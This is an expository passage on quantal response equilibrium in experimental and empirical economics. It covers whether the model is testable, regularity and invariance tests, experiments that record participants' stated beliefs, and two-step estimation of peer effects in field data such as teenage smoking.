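Selten and colleagues' more serious complaint concerns λ. Brunner and colleagues estimated it separately for several data sets and got values from 0 to 3.62. Selten and colleagues ask what we learn about behaviour if λ has to be adjusted after every experiment. Some of the variation may be due to payoff units, because λ depends on them. But McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates also vary, even though they are all in 1982 cents. Their estimate is about 1.3 for O'Neill's zero-sum game with four options and about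 0.25 for Rapoport and Boebel's zero-sum game with five.

### Whether a good fit rules anything out

Suppose a researcher ran the friends' game and found that a share p of the participants went to the park. The logit condition is p = 1/(1 + exp(λ(2 − 3p))), which we can solve for λ:

λ = log((1 − p)/p) / (2 − 3p)

This is positive for every p below 1/2 or above 2/3, so some λ fits any such result perfectly. Because most possible results would fit, a perfect fit would not show whether the friends' expectations were right.

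Haile and colleagues find the same weakness in a game with three options per player that McKelvey and Palfrey used. It is a zero-sum game, with these payoffs to Row:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| **A2** | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| **A3** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Unless the noise is very large, Row avoids A2 because Column might play B2, and Column avoids B1 because Row might play A1. Against the two options Column still uses, A3's payoff is exactly 2 higher than A1's, so the odds of A3 over A1 are exp(2λ). Any split in which Row plays A3 at least as often as A1 matches some λ, so the one free parameter can fit the one observed number left to explain.

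These are defects of particular games, but Haile and colleagues also prove a general theorem about QRE without the logit rule. McKelvey and Palfrey's definition allows any distribution of payoff shocks with a mean of zero. Haile and colleagues show that if the shocks to an agent's options are independent but may have different distributions, a QRE can reproduce any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 in any finite game.

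Matching pennies with a prize of 9 illustrates the construction. Suppose Row plays Up 10% of the time and Column plays Left 90% of the time. Row usually makes the much worse choice, since Up is worth 8.1 against this Column and Down is worth 0.1. Now suppose Down receives a shock of +10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1, which has a mean of zero. With the positive shock, Down is worth 10.1, which beats 8.1, so Row chooses Down 90% of the time. For Column, Left is worth 0.9 and Right 0.1. A shock to Right of +9 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9 also has a mean of zero, and makes Column choose Right 10% of the time. Both players best-respond given their shocks and have correct expectations, so the consistency condition holds.

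(These shocks take only two values, and the definition requires a smooth density. Haile and colleagues replace each value with a narrow normal distribution and still match the probabilities exactly.)

Requiring the shocks to have the same distribution doesn't help if they can depend on each other. Goeree and colleagues give an example with two options worth 1 and 2. The second option's shock is uniform on an interval of length 20. The first option's shock is that number plus 2, wrapping around to the bottom of the interval if it passes the top. Both shocks have the same uniform distribution, but 90% of the time the first is higher by 2 and the worse option is chosen.

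The theorem also applies to a single person choosing alone, so the equilibrium part of the model is not the cause of the problem. Haile and colleagues argue that the consistency condition has no testable content by itself, but they say explicitly that they are not criticising QRE as an idea. Any restriction a QRE places on behaviour comes from the researcher's assumptions about the noise.

### Restoring limits within one game

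Most applications assume that the shocks are independent and identically distributed, usually with the Gumbel distribution, which restricts the model's predictions. With a single λ, the logit equilibria form a curve, which is a tiny part of the space of possible choices in a game with many options. Haile and colleagues recommend that researchers calculate the full range of predictions for their game before reporting how well the model fits.

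Goeree and colleagues wrote their 2005 paper partly in response to an earlier draft by Haile and colleagues. They require the choice rule to be regular instead of restricting the shocks.

Monotonicity restricts choices within one game more than the other three axioms of regularity do. It requires options with higher expected payoffs to be more likely than those with lower ones, and an experimenter can check it without estimating anything. In Ochs's game, the probability of Up must be at least 0.5 and that of Left between 0.2 and 0.5, an area that covers 15% of all possible pairs of probabilities. The first three blocks of Ochs's data fall inside this area, but the last one doesn't. In Goeree and colleagues' version of the game, where the loser pays 1, the area is a sixth of the total when the prize is 9 and stays below a quarter however large the prize.

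Monotonicity holds if the shocks are independent and identically distributed, or under the weaker assumption that swapping them between options leaves their joint distribution unchanged. But ordinary-looking shocks can break it. Suppose that three options are worth 1, 2 and 3 and have independent normal shocks with variances of 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The first option is chosen about 26% of the time, because its shock is often large, while the second is almost never chosen, although it is worth more.

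In an experiment by Goeree and García-Pola, participants mostly chose an option that can't be the most frequent choice in any regular QRE, which shows that monotonicity can fail in the laboratory. Earlier, Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence of such failures.

### Restoring limits across games

Experimenters can also test QRE by changing the game and assuming that the distribution of the shocks stays the same. Haile and colleagues call this assumption invariance. It restricts how choices can change even if nobody knows the distribution. Suppose an experimenter changes the payoffs and lists a player's options from the largest rise in expected payoff to the smallest. The probability that the player chooses the first option must not fall, nor must the probability that they choose one of the first two, and so on down the list.

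Haile and colleagues also suggest removing options instead of changing payoffs. A person choosing alone should never become less likely to take an option when another is removed. In a game, removing an option normally changes the opponents' behaviour as well. To prevent this, they propose games in which one player moves first and the other sees the move. The second player's reaction to any given move then stays the same whichever options the first player has.

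Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turned the idea of invariance into a formal test. Their condition generalises the entropy result for the logit rule: with any additive shocks, the agent behaves as if maximising expected payoff minus a cost that depends only on the choice probabilities. Let u and π be an agent's expected payoffs and choice probabilities in one game, u′ and π′ those in another, and c the cost. Since π is optimal in the first game and π′ in the second,

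u·π − c(π) ≥ u·π′ − c(π′) and u′·π′ − c(π′) ≥ u′·π − c(π)

where the dot means multiplying option by option and adding up. Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves

(u′ − u)·(π′ − π) ≥ 0

Options whose payoffs rise the most from one game to another must, on balance, gain probability. Similar inequalities hold for longer chains of games, and together these inequalities are called cyclic monotonicity.

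The 96 participants, all undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, played card games with three options, 1, 2 and J (for joker). In Game 1, Row gets 30 at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (J, J) and 10 elsewhere, and Column gets 10 where Row gets 30 and 30 elsewhere. The other games change only Row's payoffs. Row gets 55 at (J, J) in Game 2, 25 at (1, 1) and (2, 2) in Game 3, and 20 at (1, 1) in Game 4. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays each option a third of the time in all four games. Participants met a new random opponent each round and played in both roles.

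With all participants pooled, Melo and colleagues clearly reject QRE. The test statistic is 68.2, and the 5% critical value is 30.0. Row's choices account for the whole statistic, since Column's choices satisfied every inequality.

Games 3 and 4 show what went wrong. The table gives the expected payoff of each of Row's options, given how often Column actually made each choice.

| Row's option | Game 3: payoff | Game 3: chosen | Game 4: payoff | Game 4: chosen |
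|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20.3 | 34% | 17.8 | 47% |
| **2** | 20.0 | 46% | 19.7 | 22% |
| **J** | 18.4 | 20% | 17.3 | 31% |

Option 2 lost the least value between the games, so its share should have risen. Instead, it halved. The sum in the inequality is −0.39, but QRE requires it to be zero or more. In Game 4, Row participants chose the best option least often.

The rejection assumes that everyone draws shocks from the same distribution, so Melo and colleagues also tested each participant separately. Using each participant's own choices in the opposite role as that person's expectations, they rejected QRE for 29 of the 96 participants at the 5% level. They conclude that QRE survives for most individuals once the distribution may differ between people. This reading is generous, because each participant played only about 40 rounds, and those in two of the three sessions met only two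 of the games, which leaves a single comparison per role. Participants violated around 40% of their inequalities on average, mostly by too little for the test to detect.

### What the belief reports add

From time to time, Melo and colleagues asked participants, after they had chosen but before they saw the result, how likely the opponent was to play each option. They did not pay for accuracy, to keep the instructions simple. They then reran the individual tests with these stated beliefs in place of the opponents' actual frequencies:

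| Source of the expectations | Row choices: QRE rejected | Column choices: QRE rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents' actual choices** | 7 of 96 | 16 of 96 |
| **Stated beliefs** | 5 of 59 | 10 of 61 |

The proportions hardly differ, which would happen if the reports were accurate, but also if the test were too weak for the source of the expectations to matter. Melo and colleagues think meaningless reports would have led to more rejections, but they advise treating the results with caution. They also point out that a test of one person's choices is not a test of equilibrium. It checks whether that person responded sensibly to some expectation, but not whether the opponents did the same.

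Their pooled result has a simple possible explanation, which belief reports might have confirmed or ruled out. If participants in the role of Row expected Column to choose all three options equally often, their expected payoffs from options 1, 2 and J would be 21.7, 21.7 and 16.7 in Game 3, and 20, 16.7 and 16.7 in Game 4. That would explain why they chose J least often in Game 3 and option 1 most often in Game 4. With these payoffs, the sum that was −0.39 becomes +1.0, and the inequality also holds for every other pair of the four games. On this explanation, Row followed the noisy choice rule but had the wrong expectations. The choices fit equally well if Row's expectations were correct but the shocks changed from game to game, in which case the invariance assumption failed. Melo and colleagues' test could also reject because participants were not risk neutral or because the data contain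 more than one equilibrium, although allowing for risk aversion made little difference to their results.

### The same choices under different expectations

A good fit has the same ambiguity. In periods 33–48 of Ochs's experiment, the logit equilibrium at λ = 3.31 matches both frequencies almost exactly. But a logit responder's choice probability depends on λ and on the expected payoffs together, and a different λ can compensate for a different expectation. Each row of this table reproduces the observed 0.610 for Up and 0.302 for Left:

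| λ | Row expects Left | Column expects Up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.876 |
| 2 | 0.361 | 0.688 |
| 3.3 | 0.297 | 0.614 |
| 10 | 0.232 | 0.538 |

The consistency condition selects the third row because it is the only row where the expectations match the actual frequencies. This choice is an assumption, because the data would look the same if participants were less precise than estimated and exaggerated how often their opponents favoured one side.

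The near-agreement in this block is still some evidence for correct expectations if we assume that Row and Column share the same λ. With a shared λ and correct expectations, one parameter has to fit both observed frequencies, and most pairs of frequencies would not fit. If Row and Column can differ in precision, the near-agreement no longer provides that support, because any pair of frequencies inside the 15% region then fits some pair of λ's.

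In the first block, conversely, Row's and Column's choices imply very different values of λ if both had correct expectations. But two players with the same λ of 1.85 would also choose this way if Row expected Left 24% of the time, when it was 37%, and Column expected Up 63% of the time, when it was 53%. Ochs's data can't separate unequal precision from mistaken expectations, and more rounds of the same experiment wouldn't help.

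## Experiments that also record beliefs

Ochs did not ask participants what they expected the other side to do, but later experimenters did. Comparing the average belief about an option with how often people chose it tests the consistency condition directly. Comparing each person's choice with that person's belief tests the logit rule. If the same person reports a belief several times, the spread of the reports shows whether that person has a stable expectation to test.

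### Paying for honest reports

Melo and colleagues did not pay for accuracy, but most experimenters do, so that participants have a reason to think about the question. The payment has to make an honest report the best one. Suppose a participant believes that the opponent will play Left with probability p and reports q. The quadratic scoring rule pays 1 − (1 − q)² if the opponent plays Left and 1 − q² otherwise. The expected payment works out at

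1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

which is highest when q = p.

This works only for people who want to maximize their average payment. Someone who is 90% sure the opponent will play Left, and who values money by its square root, does best by reporting about 83%. The lower report reduces their average payment slightly but also reduces their loss if the opponent plays Right. A group of cautious people would therefore seem to expect more even play than they do.

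Goeree and Louis avoid this with a rule that turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. The participant marks a point on a line between the two options, and the computer draws two random points on the same line. The participant wins if their mark is closer to the opponent's choice than at least one of the random points. The formula for the chance of winning is the same as before. Because there is only one prize, participants want the highest chance of winning it, however cautious they are.

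Friedman and Ward use a list of 101 questions. Question n offers a choice between $5 if a randomly drawn opponent chose Left and $5 with probability n%. A person who thinks there is a 60% chance that the opponent chose Left prefers the bet on the opponent before question 60 and the lottery after it. The participant types in one number, the computer fills in the answers, and one question, picked at random, determines the payment.

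Under all these rules, participants do best by reporting what they believe, but a careless report loses them so little money that they have little reason to think hard. A participant in Friedman and Ward's experiment who believed 60% and reported 80% would lose about 9 cents on average if that round counted for payment. Since only two of the 40 belief rounds counted, the expected loss was about half a cent.

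### Six games without feedback

Friedman and Ward had 164 people, mainly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, play matching pennies. Every win pays 20 except Row's win at (Up, Left), which pays X. The values of X are 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 and 1. A payoff of 20 gives a 20% chance of winning $10. At X = 80 the payoffs have the same proportions as in Ochs's game, so in the Nash equilibrium Row again plays Up with probability 0.5 and Column plays Left with probability 0.2.

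Participants kept the role of Row or Column throughout. Each first made 20 choices against randomly drawn opponents. Then 110 of them played 40 rounds in which they stated a belief before making a choice, while the other 54 only made choices. The six games came up repeatedly, mixed with a few others. The beliefs were about choices that players in the other role had already made in the first 20 rounds. Nobody saw any results until the end, so a participant who reported 70% in one round and 50% in a later one did so without having seen any results in between. Participants earned $19.50 on average, including $10 for showing up.

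The table shows how often participants chose each option in the first part, and the median belief about those choices.

| Row's prize at Up and Left | Up, chosen | Up, Column's median belief | Left, chosen | Left, Row's median belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 80% | 27% | 20% |
| 40 | 42% | 69% | 25% | 32.5% |
| 10 | 51% | 33% | 66% | 65% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% | 74% | 70% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 74% | 70% |
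| 1 | 31% | 10% | 74% | 74% |

The median Row was wrong by at most about 7 percentage points, while the median Column was wrong by between 18 and 30 points in every game. Columns expected Row to choose Up when X was large and to avoid it when X was small, but Row's choices hardly changed with the prize.

The game with X = 80 settles, at least for these participants, the question that Ochs's choices left open. Row played Up half the time, which made Left and Right equally good for Column, so a Column with correct expectations would have played Left half the time at any λ. Columns played it 27% of the time, which logit responses to correct expectations cannot explain. If they expected Up 80% of the time, as the median Column reported, Right's expected payoff was 12 points higher, and a logit responder with λ of about 0.085 would play Left 27% of the time.

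### Testing best response and correct beliefs separately

Friedman and Ward combine the noisy choices of regular QRE with the noisy beliefs of Friedman's model. The combined model is based on four testable axioms. Two come from regular QRE and relax best response. Responsiveness means that an option is chosen more often when its expected payoff rises, and monotonicity means that options with higher expected payoffs are more likely to be chosen. The other two come from Friedman's model and relax correct expectations. Belief-responsiveness means that beliefs shift in the same direction as behaviour, and unbiasedness means that the median belief is correct.

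Responsiveness holds well when Friedman and Ward compare different reports by the same person. A test that pools different people rejects the axiom, but people with different beliefs may also differ in other ways. In most of the within-person comparisons, a belief one percentage point higher went with a change of at least half a point in the probability of the option it favoured. For Columns this holds even among beliefs at least 30 points away from 50%, where it is obvious which option is better. A best responder would ignore differences among such beliefs, but a logit responder would not, so this is some of the most direct evidence for the logit model's assumption that people respond noisily to their beliefs.

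Columns also satisfied monotonicity. In the 2019 version of the paper, Rows violated it in all six games, always for beliefs near the point where the two options are equally good. When X = 5, Up pays 5 if Column plays Left, and Down pays 20 if Column plays Right, so Down is better unless the probability of Left is above 80%. Yet Rows who believed this probability was between about 60% and 80% mostly chose Up. At 70%, the expected payoff is 3.5 for Up and 6 for Down, but Up wins something 70% of the time.

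Friedman and Ward explain this with a curved utility function, under which a payoff of 20 is worth less than four times a payoff of 5. With the curvature they estimate for Rows as a group, the point of indifference at X = 5 moves from 80% to about 56%, and nearly all the violations disappear. Curvature makes no difference for Column, whose two prizes are equal. Ordinary risk aversion should not cause the curvature, because the payoffs are chances of winning a single prize. The participants may have treated the points as money anyway, or liked to win something. The 2024 version of the paper states monotonicity in terms of utility instead of the table's payoffs, and no longer rejects it.

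Beliefs also moved in the same direction as behaviour from game to game, as belief-responsiveness requires, with one significant exception. Rows played Up more often at X = 10 than at X = 40, but Columns expected Up far less often at X = 10. Beliefs moved much more than behaviour did.

Unbiasedness, the axiom closest to the consistency condition, is the one that fails in every version of the paper. For Columns it fails in all six games. Subjects knew roughly how a change in payoffs would change the other side's behaviour and responded sensibly to their beliefs, but half of them had the wrong probabilities.

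### Why Column did worse than Row

Subjects were randomly assigned to play Row or Column, and all saw the same games, so something about the role must have caused the difference. Friedman and Ward think Row's role makes people reason further about their opponents.

Friedman and Ward's evidence comes from two extra games that are mirror images of each other. In each, one player has an option that is better whatever the other does. The other player has one option that is best against that choice and one that is best against random play. Friedman and Ward asked the first player how likely the opponent was to choose the best response to the better option. Row players put the chance at 56% on average and column players at 33%, but the true figure was about 78% in both cases. Row players also took longer to state their beliefs.

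Rows had more accurate beliefs than Columns throughout, which Friedman and Ward attribute to salience. Column can easily picture Row as someone who goes for the biggest number in the table. Column's own payoffs have no biggest number, so a Row who wants to predict Column has to ask what Column expects Row to do. This explanation may be right, but the experiment shows only that the role matters, not how. The stakes can't explain the difference, since Row has more to win than Column in some of the games and less in others.

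The experiment also did not test what people believe once they have seen results. In Ochs's game, where participants got feedback, the two sides' choices became consistent with correct expectations and a common λ in periods 33–48. A Column player who expected Up 80% of the time but saw it half the time would presumably notice the difference.

### Beliefs that vary without any news

Each participant stated a belief about each game five times. The highest and lowest reports were 23 points apart on average, which is a lot, though less than the 33 points expected from picking five numbers at random from a range of 50.

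Some of this could be sloppy reporting of a steady belief, but not all of it, because the changes predict the person's choices. Friedman and Ward also argue that sloppy reporting alone cannot explain the bias in Columns' beliefs. Suppose that half of all true beliefs about Up at X = 80 were above the actual 50%, as unbiasedness requires, and that a report was as likely to be above the true belief as below it. Then at most three quarters of the reports would be above 50%, made up of all the reports from people with true beliefs above 50% and half of the others. In fact far more than three quarters were above 50%, so the true beliefs must have been biased as well.

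In their 2019 version, Friedman and Ward compare the two kinds of noise by removing one at a time. They first predict choices by assuming that everyone best-responds to their own stated beliefs, and then by assuming that everyone has correct expectations but chooses noisily. The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual choice frequencies.

| | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated beliefs, best responses** | 0.30 | 0.13 |
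| **Correct expectations, noisy choices** | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The QRE assumption predicts choices better than stated beliefs do for Row, whose beliefs were accurate but whose decision was difficult. Stated beliefs do better for Column, who only had to decide whether Up was more likely than not. Correcting Column's beliefs for their average bias before predicting the best response raises the prediction error from 0.13 to 0.21, which is a reason to take the reports seriously even though they are mistaken.

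### Matching pennies with feedback

Goeree and Louis ran five versions of matching pennies with 16 people in each session. In each of eight rounds, participants met a new opponent and afterwards learned what that opponent had chosen. In the first version, Row gets 20 for a match and 10 otherwise. Column gets 60 at one of the two mismatches, 20 at the other and 10 for a match. The other versions only add constants to these payoffs. One, for example, adds 40 to both of Row's payoffs whenever Column plays the first option.

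Such constants cancel when a player compares the two options, so Nash equilibrium, logit equilibrium and level-k reasoning all predict the same behaviour in all five versions. But both choices and stated beliefs differed between versions, and in each version the average belief differed significantly from the average choice. Row players chose the option that was better given their own stated belief 58% of the time, and Column players did so 72% of the time.

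The average choices and beliefs fell inside the M equilibrium region in every version. This is only mild support for M equilibrium, because in these games the region covers a sixth of all possible pairs of choice probabilities and 42% of all possible pairs of beliefs. M equilibrium also doesn't explain why a constant should matter, but the recorded beliefs help explain it. Goeree and Louis ran two games with three options that again differ only by constants, and in both the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose the third option. This equilibrium pays each player 30 in one game and 200 in the other. In the game with 30, beliefs concentrated on the first two options. In the game with 200, beliefs were much more spread out, and people's choices were less well matched to each other's. The larger payoff seems to have drawn some people's attention to the equilibrium but not everyone's.

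### Thirteen games with three options

Goeree and García-Pola have the largest collection of games with both choices and beliefs. They recruited 141 people, in groups of eight or nine, to play ten games with two players and three with three players, all with three options. Participants played some games for seven rounds and the others for fifteen, with feedback after each round. In each round, they received either their payoff from the game or their payment for the belief. Goeree and García-Pola used a version of the slider rule for the beliefs.

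In all thirteen games, the average belief differed significantly from the average choice. Each time, people on average correctly identified the most popular option but underestimated how popular it was. The shortfall averaged 18 percentage points. It ranged from 2 points, in a game where people chose the option 48% of the time and expected 46%, to 36 points, in a game where they chose it 88% of the time and expected 52%.

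Part of this shortfall may come from averaging. If the true figure is 90%, a report can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low, so scattered reports pull the average towards the middle even when the typical person is right. In Friedman and Ward's data, for example, Columns played Left 74% of the time at X = 5, and Rows' median belief was 70% but their mean belief was 61%. Goeree and García-Pola test only averages. But a shortfall of 36 points would need a great deal of scatter, and the consistency condition requires more than a correct median.

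Inexperience probably explains another part of the shortfall, which averages 28 points in the three games that people played for seven rounds and 15 points in the other ten. Learning would produce this pattern, but the comparison is rough because the games differ in other ways too. No game lasted more than fifteen rounds, compared with 200 in Selten and Chmura's experiment, so these data can't show whether the remaining gap would have closed with more play.

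Level-k reasoning fits the beliefs no better. A level-1 player expects others to choose each option equally often, and a player at any higher level is certain what the others will do. Only 3.7% of the stated beliefs matched either pattern. This test is strict, because someone who reasons roughly this way but is less than certain would fail it.

Goeree and García-Pola's own condition does better, with 78% of beliefs consequentially unbiased, which in their model means that they implied the right best option. How informative this is depends on the game. In the game from their paper described earlier, in which participants chose B 88% of the time, every belief passed. But no belief could have failed, because B and Y were worth the same against the actual choices, to the precision of the published frequencies, and R is never better than B whatever one expects.

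### One set of choices and two values of λ

In another of the thirteen games, a logit equilibrium can fit choices almost perfectly but get the expectations wrong. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 10 | 120 | 10 |
| **B** | 10 | 100 | 240 |
| **Y** | 10 | 110 | 120 |

In the only Nash equilibrium that Goeree and García-Pola find, both players choose R, but hardly anybody did. The next table shows what people chose, what they expected, and each option's expected payoff, calculated once from the choices and once from the average belief.

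| Option | Chosen | Average belief | Payoff against actual choices | Payoff against average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 7% | 13% | 88 | 68 |
| **B** | 71% | 53% | 125 | 136 |
| **Y** | 22% | 34% | 105 | 100 |

Goeree and García-Pola estimate λ = 0.063, at which the logit equilibrium predicts choice frequencies of 8%, 71% and 22%. These fit the observed choices well, and the mismatch appears only in the recorded beliefs, where participants expected B 53% of the time, not 71%. If we put their average belief into the logit rule instead of the actual choices, λ = 0.034 gives 7%, 71% and 21%, which fits the choices equally well.

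The logit rule survives in both calculations, but λ is almost twice as large in one as in the other. People underestimated how often others would choose B and overestimated Y, which made B look better than it was. A researcher who assumes correct expectations has to explain the popularity of B by precision instead, and so concludes that people are more precise than they are. (The calculation treats everyone as holding the average belief, so it is only approximate.)

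In this game, 98% of reported beliefs were consequentially unbiased. But B is the best option for about 92% of all possible beliefs, so a belief chosen at random would usually have been consequentially unbiased too.

### Whether asking changes the answer

Stating a belief may make people think about the game differently. Friedman and Ward's experiment included 54 participants who never stated beliefs, and their choices were the same in both parts. But the choices of participants who stated beliefs changed significantly. Once they had to state a belief first, row players chose Up 12 percentage points less often at X = 80 and 19 points more often at X = 5. Column players' choices changed by at most 10 points.

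Friedman and Ward think that asking players for their beliefs made Rows reason further about Column, and made Columns more careful to act on beliefs that stayed much the same. If so, Rows' beliefs before they were asked were closer to even than the beliefs they reported. The consistency condition would then fail for Rows as well, and the beliefs in the table may be more accurate than those behind the choices in the first part.

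Other experiments, several of which Friedman and Ward review, have found that asking for beliefs has a smaller effect on play or none. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had people play an asymmetric matching pennies game many times with feedback and paid them for their beliefs by the quadratic rule. Asking for beliefs did not change play. Participants best-responded to their stated beliefs 75% of the time, compared with 64% for Row and 85% for Column in Friedman and Ward's experiment. Rutström and Wilcox (2009), who also repeated one game with feedback, found an effect for only one of the two roles and only in early rounds.

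Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, asked players to state their beliefs about their opponent once in each of a set of games. Each player had three options, and players could solve the games by ruling out inferior options step by step. Asking for beliefs did not affect choices, but the beliefs were more sophisticated than the choices, as if people reasoned further about their opponent when predicting the opponent's behaviour than when responding to it. As in most such experiments, the beliefs were also too close to equal probabilities.

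That result is a problem for using stated beliefs in place of the consistency condition, which is about the expectations people act on. If people forecast better when asked, their stated beliefs may be accurate while their choices rest on something cruder. Feedback seems to reduce the problem, perhaps because people who have seen many results already have a forecast in mind.

### What a wrong expectation costs

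A gap between beliefs and behaviour can be statistically significant and still matter little to the person who holds the belief. Suppose a Column player in Friedman and Ward's experiment best-responded to the median belief in each of the six games. At X = 5, 2 and 1, Column would have chosen the better option, since the median belief and the actual frequency of Up are both below one half. At X = 80 both options were equally good, so Column would have lost nothing even though the belief was wrong by 30 percentage points. Column would have lost about half a point at X = 10, and at X = 40 about 3 points, or 32 cents if the round counted for payment. With so little at stake, people have little reason to correct such beliefs and might learn slowly even with experience.

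Column's loss doesn't measure how much the mistake matters to the equilibrium, though, because the mistake also changes Row's payoff from Up. At X = 80, a logit responder who knew that Row played Up half the time would have played Left half the time, making Up worth 40 to Row. Because Columns overestimated how often Rows would play Up, they played Left only 27% of the time, and Up was worth 21. Rows seem to have anticipated this, since their median belief was that Columns would play Left 20% of the time.

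## Surveys and field data

Experimenters set the payoffs in the laboratory, but field researchers have to estimate them from behaviour, such as teenagers' decisions about whether to smoke or restaurant chains' decisions about where to open. That behaviour also depends on expectations, which researchers usually can't observe. Most field studies therefore assume that expectations equal actual choice probabilities. A few test that assumption, either by asking people what they expect or by inferring their expectations from their choices.

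### Estimating payoffs in two steps

*Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interactions* (Bajari, Hong and colleagues, 2010) presents a method for estimating games in which agents have private payoff shocks. Like the payoff method for estimating λ in the laboratory, it replaces expectations with observed choice frequencies, but the payoffs are also unknown.

The conformity model shows the steps. Applying the inverse of tanh to the choice rule m = tanh(λ(h + J mᵉ)) gives

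artanh(m) = λh + λJ mᵉ

where the left-hand side is half the logarithm of the odds of choosing +1. The consistency condition allows the researcher to replace mᵉ with m.

1. Calculate the mean choice m in each town from the share of commuters who cycle.
2. Find the values of λh and λJ for which artanh(m) = λh + λJ m fits the towns best.

Two towns with the same preferences have mean choices m of 0.907 (95% cycle) and −0.753 (12% cycle), so their values of artanh(m) are 1.510 and −0.980. Dividing the difference in artanh(m), 2.490, by the difference in m, 1.660, gives λJ = 1.5. Then λh = 1.510 − 1.5 × 0.907 = 0.15. These are the values used to produce the two towns in an earlier example, where h = 0.1, J = 1 and λ = 1.5. With data on individuals, the second step is a logit regression of each person's choice on their own characteristics and their town's mean choice.

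Choices reveal only the products λh and λJ, so researchers usually set λ to 1 and measure payoffs relative to the noise.

A researcher can't tell from one town how much people's choices depend on what they expect others to do. The town where 95% cycle fits λJ = 1.5 and λh = 0.15, but it fits λJ = 0 and λh = 1.510 equally well, in which case its people like cycling and don't care what others do. Comparing towns helps, but towns differ in other ways. Hills, for example, may put people off cycling both directly and by lowering the number of cyclists they expect. Blume, Brock and colleagues explain that a researcher can still separate the two effects because the mean choice can't go below −1. As towns get hillier, the direct effect keeps growing while the effect through expectations levels off. Separating the effects this way requires data on towns that differ greatly in hilliness.

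In a game between two firms, researchers usually look for a variable that changes one firm's choice without directly affecting the other firm's payoff. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types*, a 2016 paper, describes this as varying a player's beliefs while keeping that player's payoffs fixed. Economists call the assumption that such a variable exists an exclusion restriction.

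In a 2006 version of their paper, Bajari and colleagues applied their method to analysts' recommendations of high-technology stocks between 1998 and 2003. They found that strategic motives seemed to be important to the analysts. This finding depends on the assumption that the analysts predicted one another correctly.

### Why several solutions complicate the method

The first step works only if everyone whose choices are averaged together is in the same equilibrium. If the two towns are equally large, pooling them gives a mean choice of 0.077. The second step would then assign that expectation to commuters who expected either 0.907 or −0.753. The researcher can avoid this problem by averaging each town separately. A market with two firms provides only one choice per firm, so the researcher has to average over many markets and assume that firms play the same equilibrium in all similar markets.

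The main alternative is maximum likelihood. As in the laboratory, the researcher has to search all the equilibria at every trial value, here of the payoffs. *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (Bisin, Moro and Topa, 2011) compared the two methods on simulated data from the conformity model, with 20,000 artificial students in each simulation. Maximum likelihood typically took more than two and a half hours, and the two-step method about half a minute. The two-step estimates were about as accurate, partly because the maximum likelihood search sometimes got stuck near the wrong equilibrium.

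Another approach is to assume a rule for which equilibrium each group plays. In one set of simulations, Bisin and colleagues let groups play any of the three equilibria but estimated the model as if none played the middle one. The estimates of J, whose true value was between 1 and 3, were too high by 0.65 on average, compared with 0.05 for the two-step estimates, which need no such rule.

Having several solutions can also be useful. The two towns above have the same payoffs, so λh and λJ can be estimated separately only because the towns are in different equilibria. Prediction is still difficult, because the estimated payoffs are compatible with both a town where 95% cycle and one where 12% do.

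### Smoking in American high schools

Bisin and colleagues applied the two-step method to teenage smoking. Their data come from Add Health, a nationally representative survey of American students in the 1994–95 school year that also records students' friendships. They used 45 high schools with at least 400 students each and coded smoking as +1 and not smoking as −1.

In Bisin and colleagues' model of smoking among students, each student cares about the average choice in the whole school, which students expect correctly, as in Brock and Durlauf's model. Each also responds to the average of their own friends' actual choices, as in a Gibbs equilibrium. With the same parameters for all schools and λ set to 1, the estimated strength of conformity is 0.72 for the school and 0.83 for friends. If all of a student's friends smoke, rather than none, the student's odds of smoking are therefore multiplied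 by exp(4 × 0.83), or about 28. Some of this may be due to smokers choosing one another as friends, which Bisin and colleagues leave aside in this paper.

They then let the parameters vary between schools. To make it easier to find every equilibrium, they dropped the influence of friends and kept only two student characteristics, age and grades. The table shows three of the schools.

| School | School-wide J | Smokers observed | Smokers in each equilibrium |
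|---|---|---|---|
| **41** | 2.67 | 5.9% | 5.9%, 17.2%, 99.8% |
| **56** | 6.50 | 18.7% | 0.2%, 18.4%, 100% |
| **72** | 0.14 | 24.4% | 24.8% |

Of the 41 schools with reported equilibria, 40 have more than one, and 35 of those 40 are in the middle one. If these 35 schools moved to their lowest equilibrium, the average share of smokers would fall by 14.3 percentage points.

The model's most surprising prediction is that removing the school-wide influence would raise smoking by about 70 percentage points. The calculation for school 56 shows why. If all its students were alike, a mean choice of −0.63 and a J of 6.5 would push each of them away from smoking with a strength of 4.1. The model can then match the school's 18% smoking rate only if students have a private preference for smoking of about 3.4, which would make almost all of them smoke if they ignored their peers.

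It is hard to believe that nearly every teenager in such a school wants to smoke. The middle equilibrium is also unstable if students revise their choices one at a time, so it would be odd for most schools to be there. Both problems would shrink if the true J were smaller. Bisin and colleagues suggest that some of the estimated school-wide influence may reflect differences between neighbourhoods. They have no data on students' expectations about the school, so they can't check whether those expectations were correct.

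### How far wrong the payoffs can be

If the consistency condition is false, the two-step method attributes the effect of wrong expectations to payoffs. For two towns with the same preferences, the error has an exact formula:

estimated λJ = true λJ × (difference in expected mean choices) / (difference in actual mean choices)

The table gives two examples with h = 0. The last column shows where each town would end up if its people learned the true share of cyclists and kept up with it as it changed.

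| True λJ | Expected shares of cyclists | Actual shares | Estimated λJ | Shares after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 75% and 25% | 82% and 18% | 1.18 | 93% and 7% |
| 0.5 | 90% and 10% | 69% and 31% | 1.05 | 50% and 50% |

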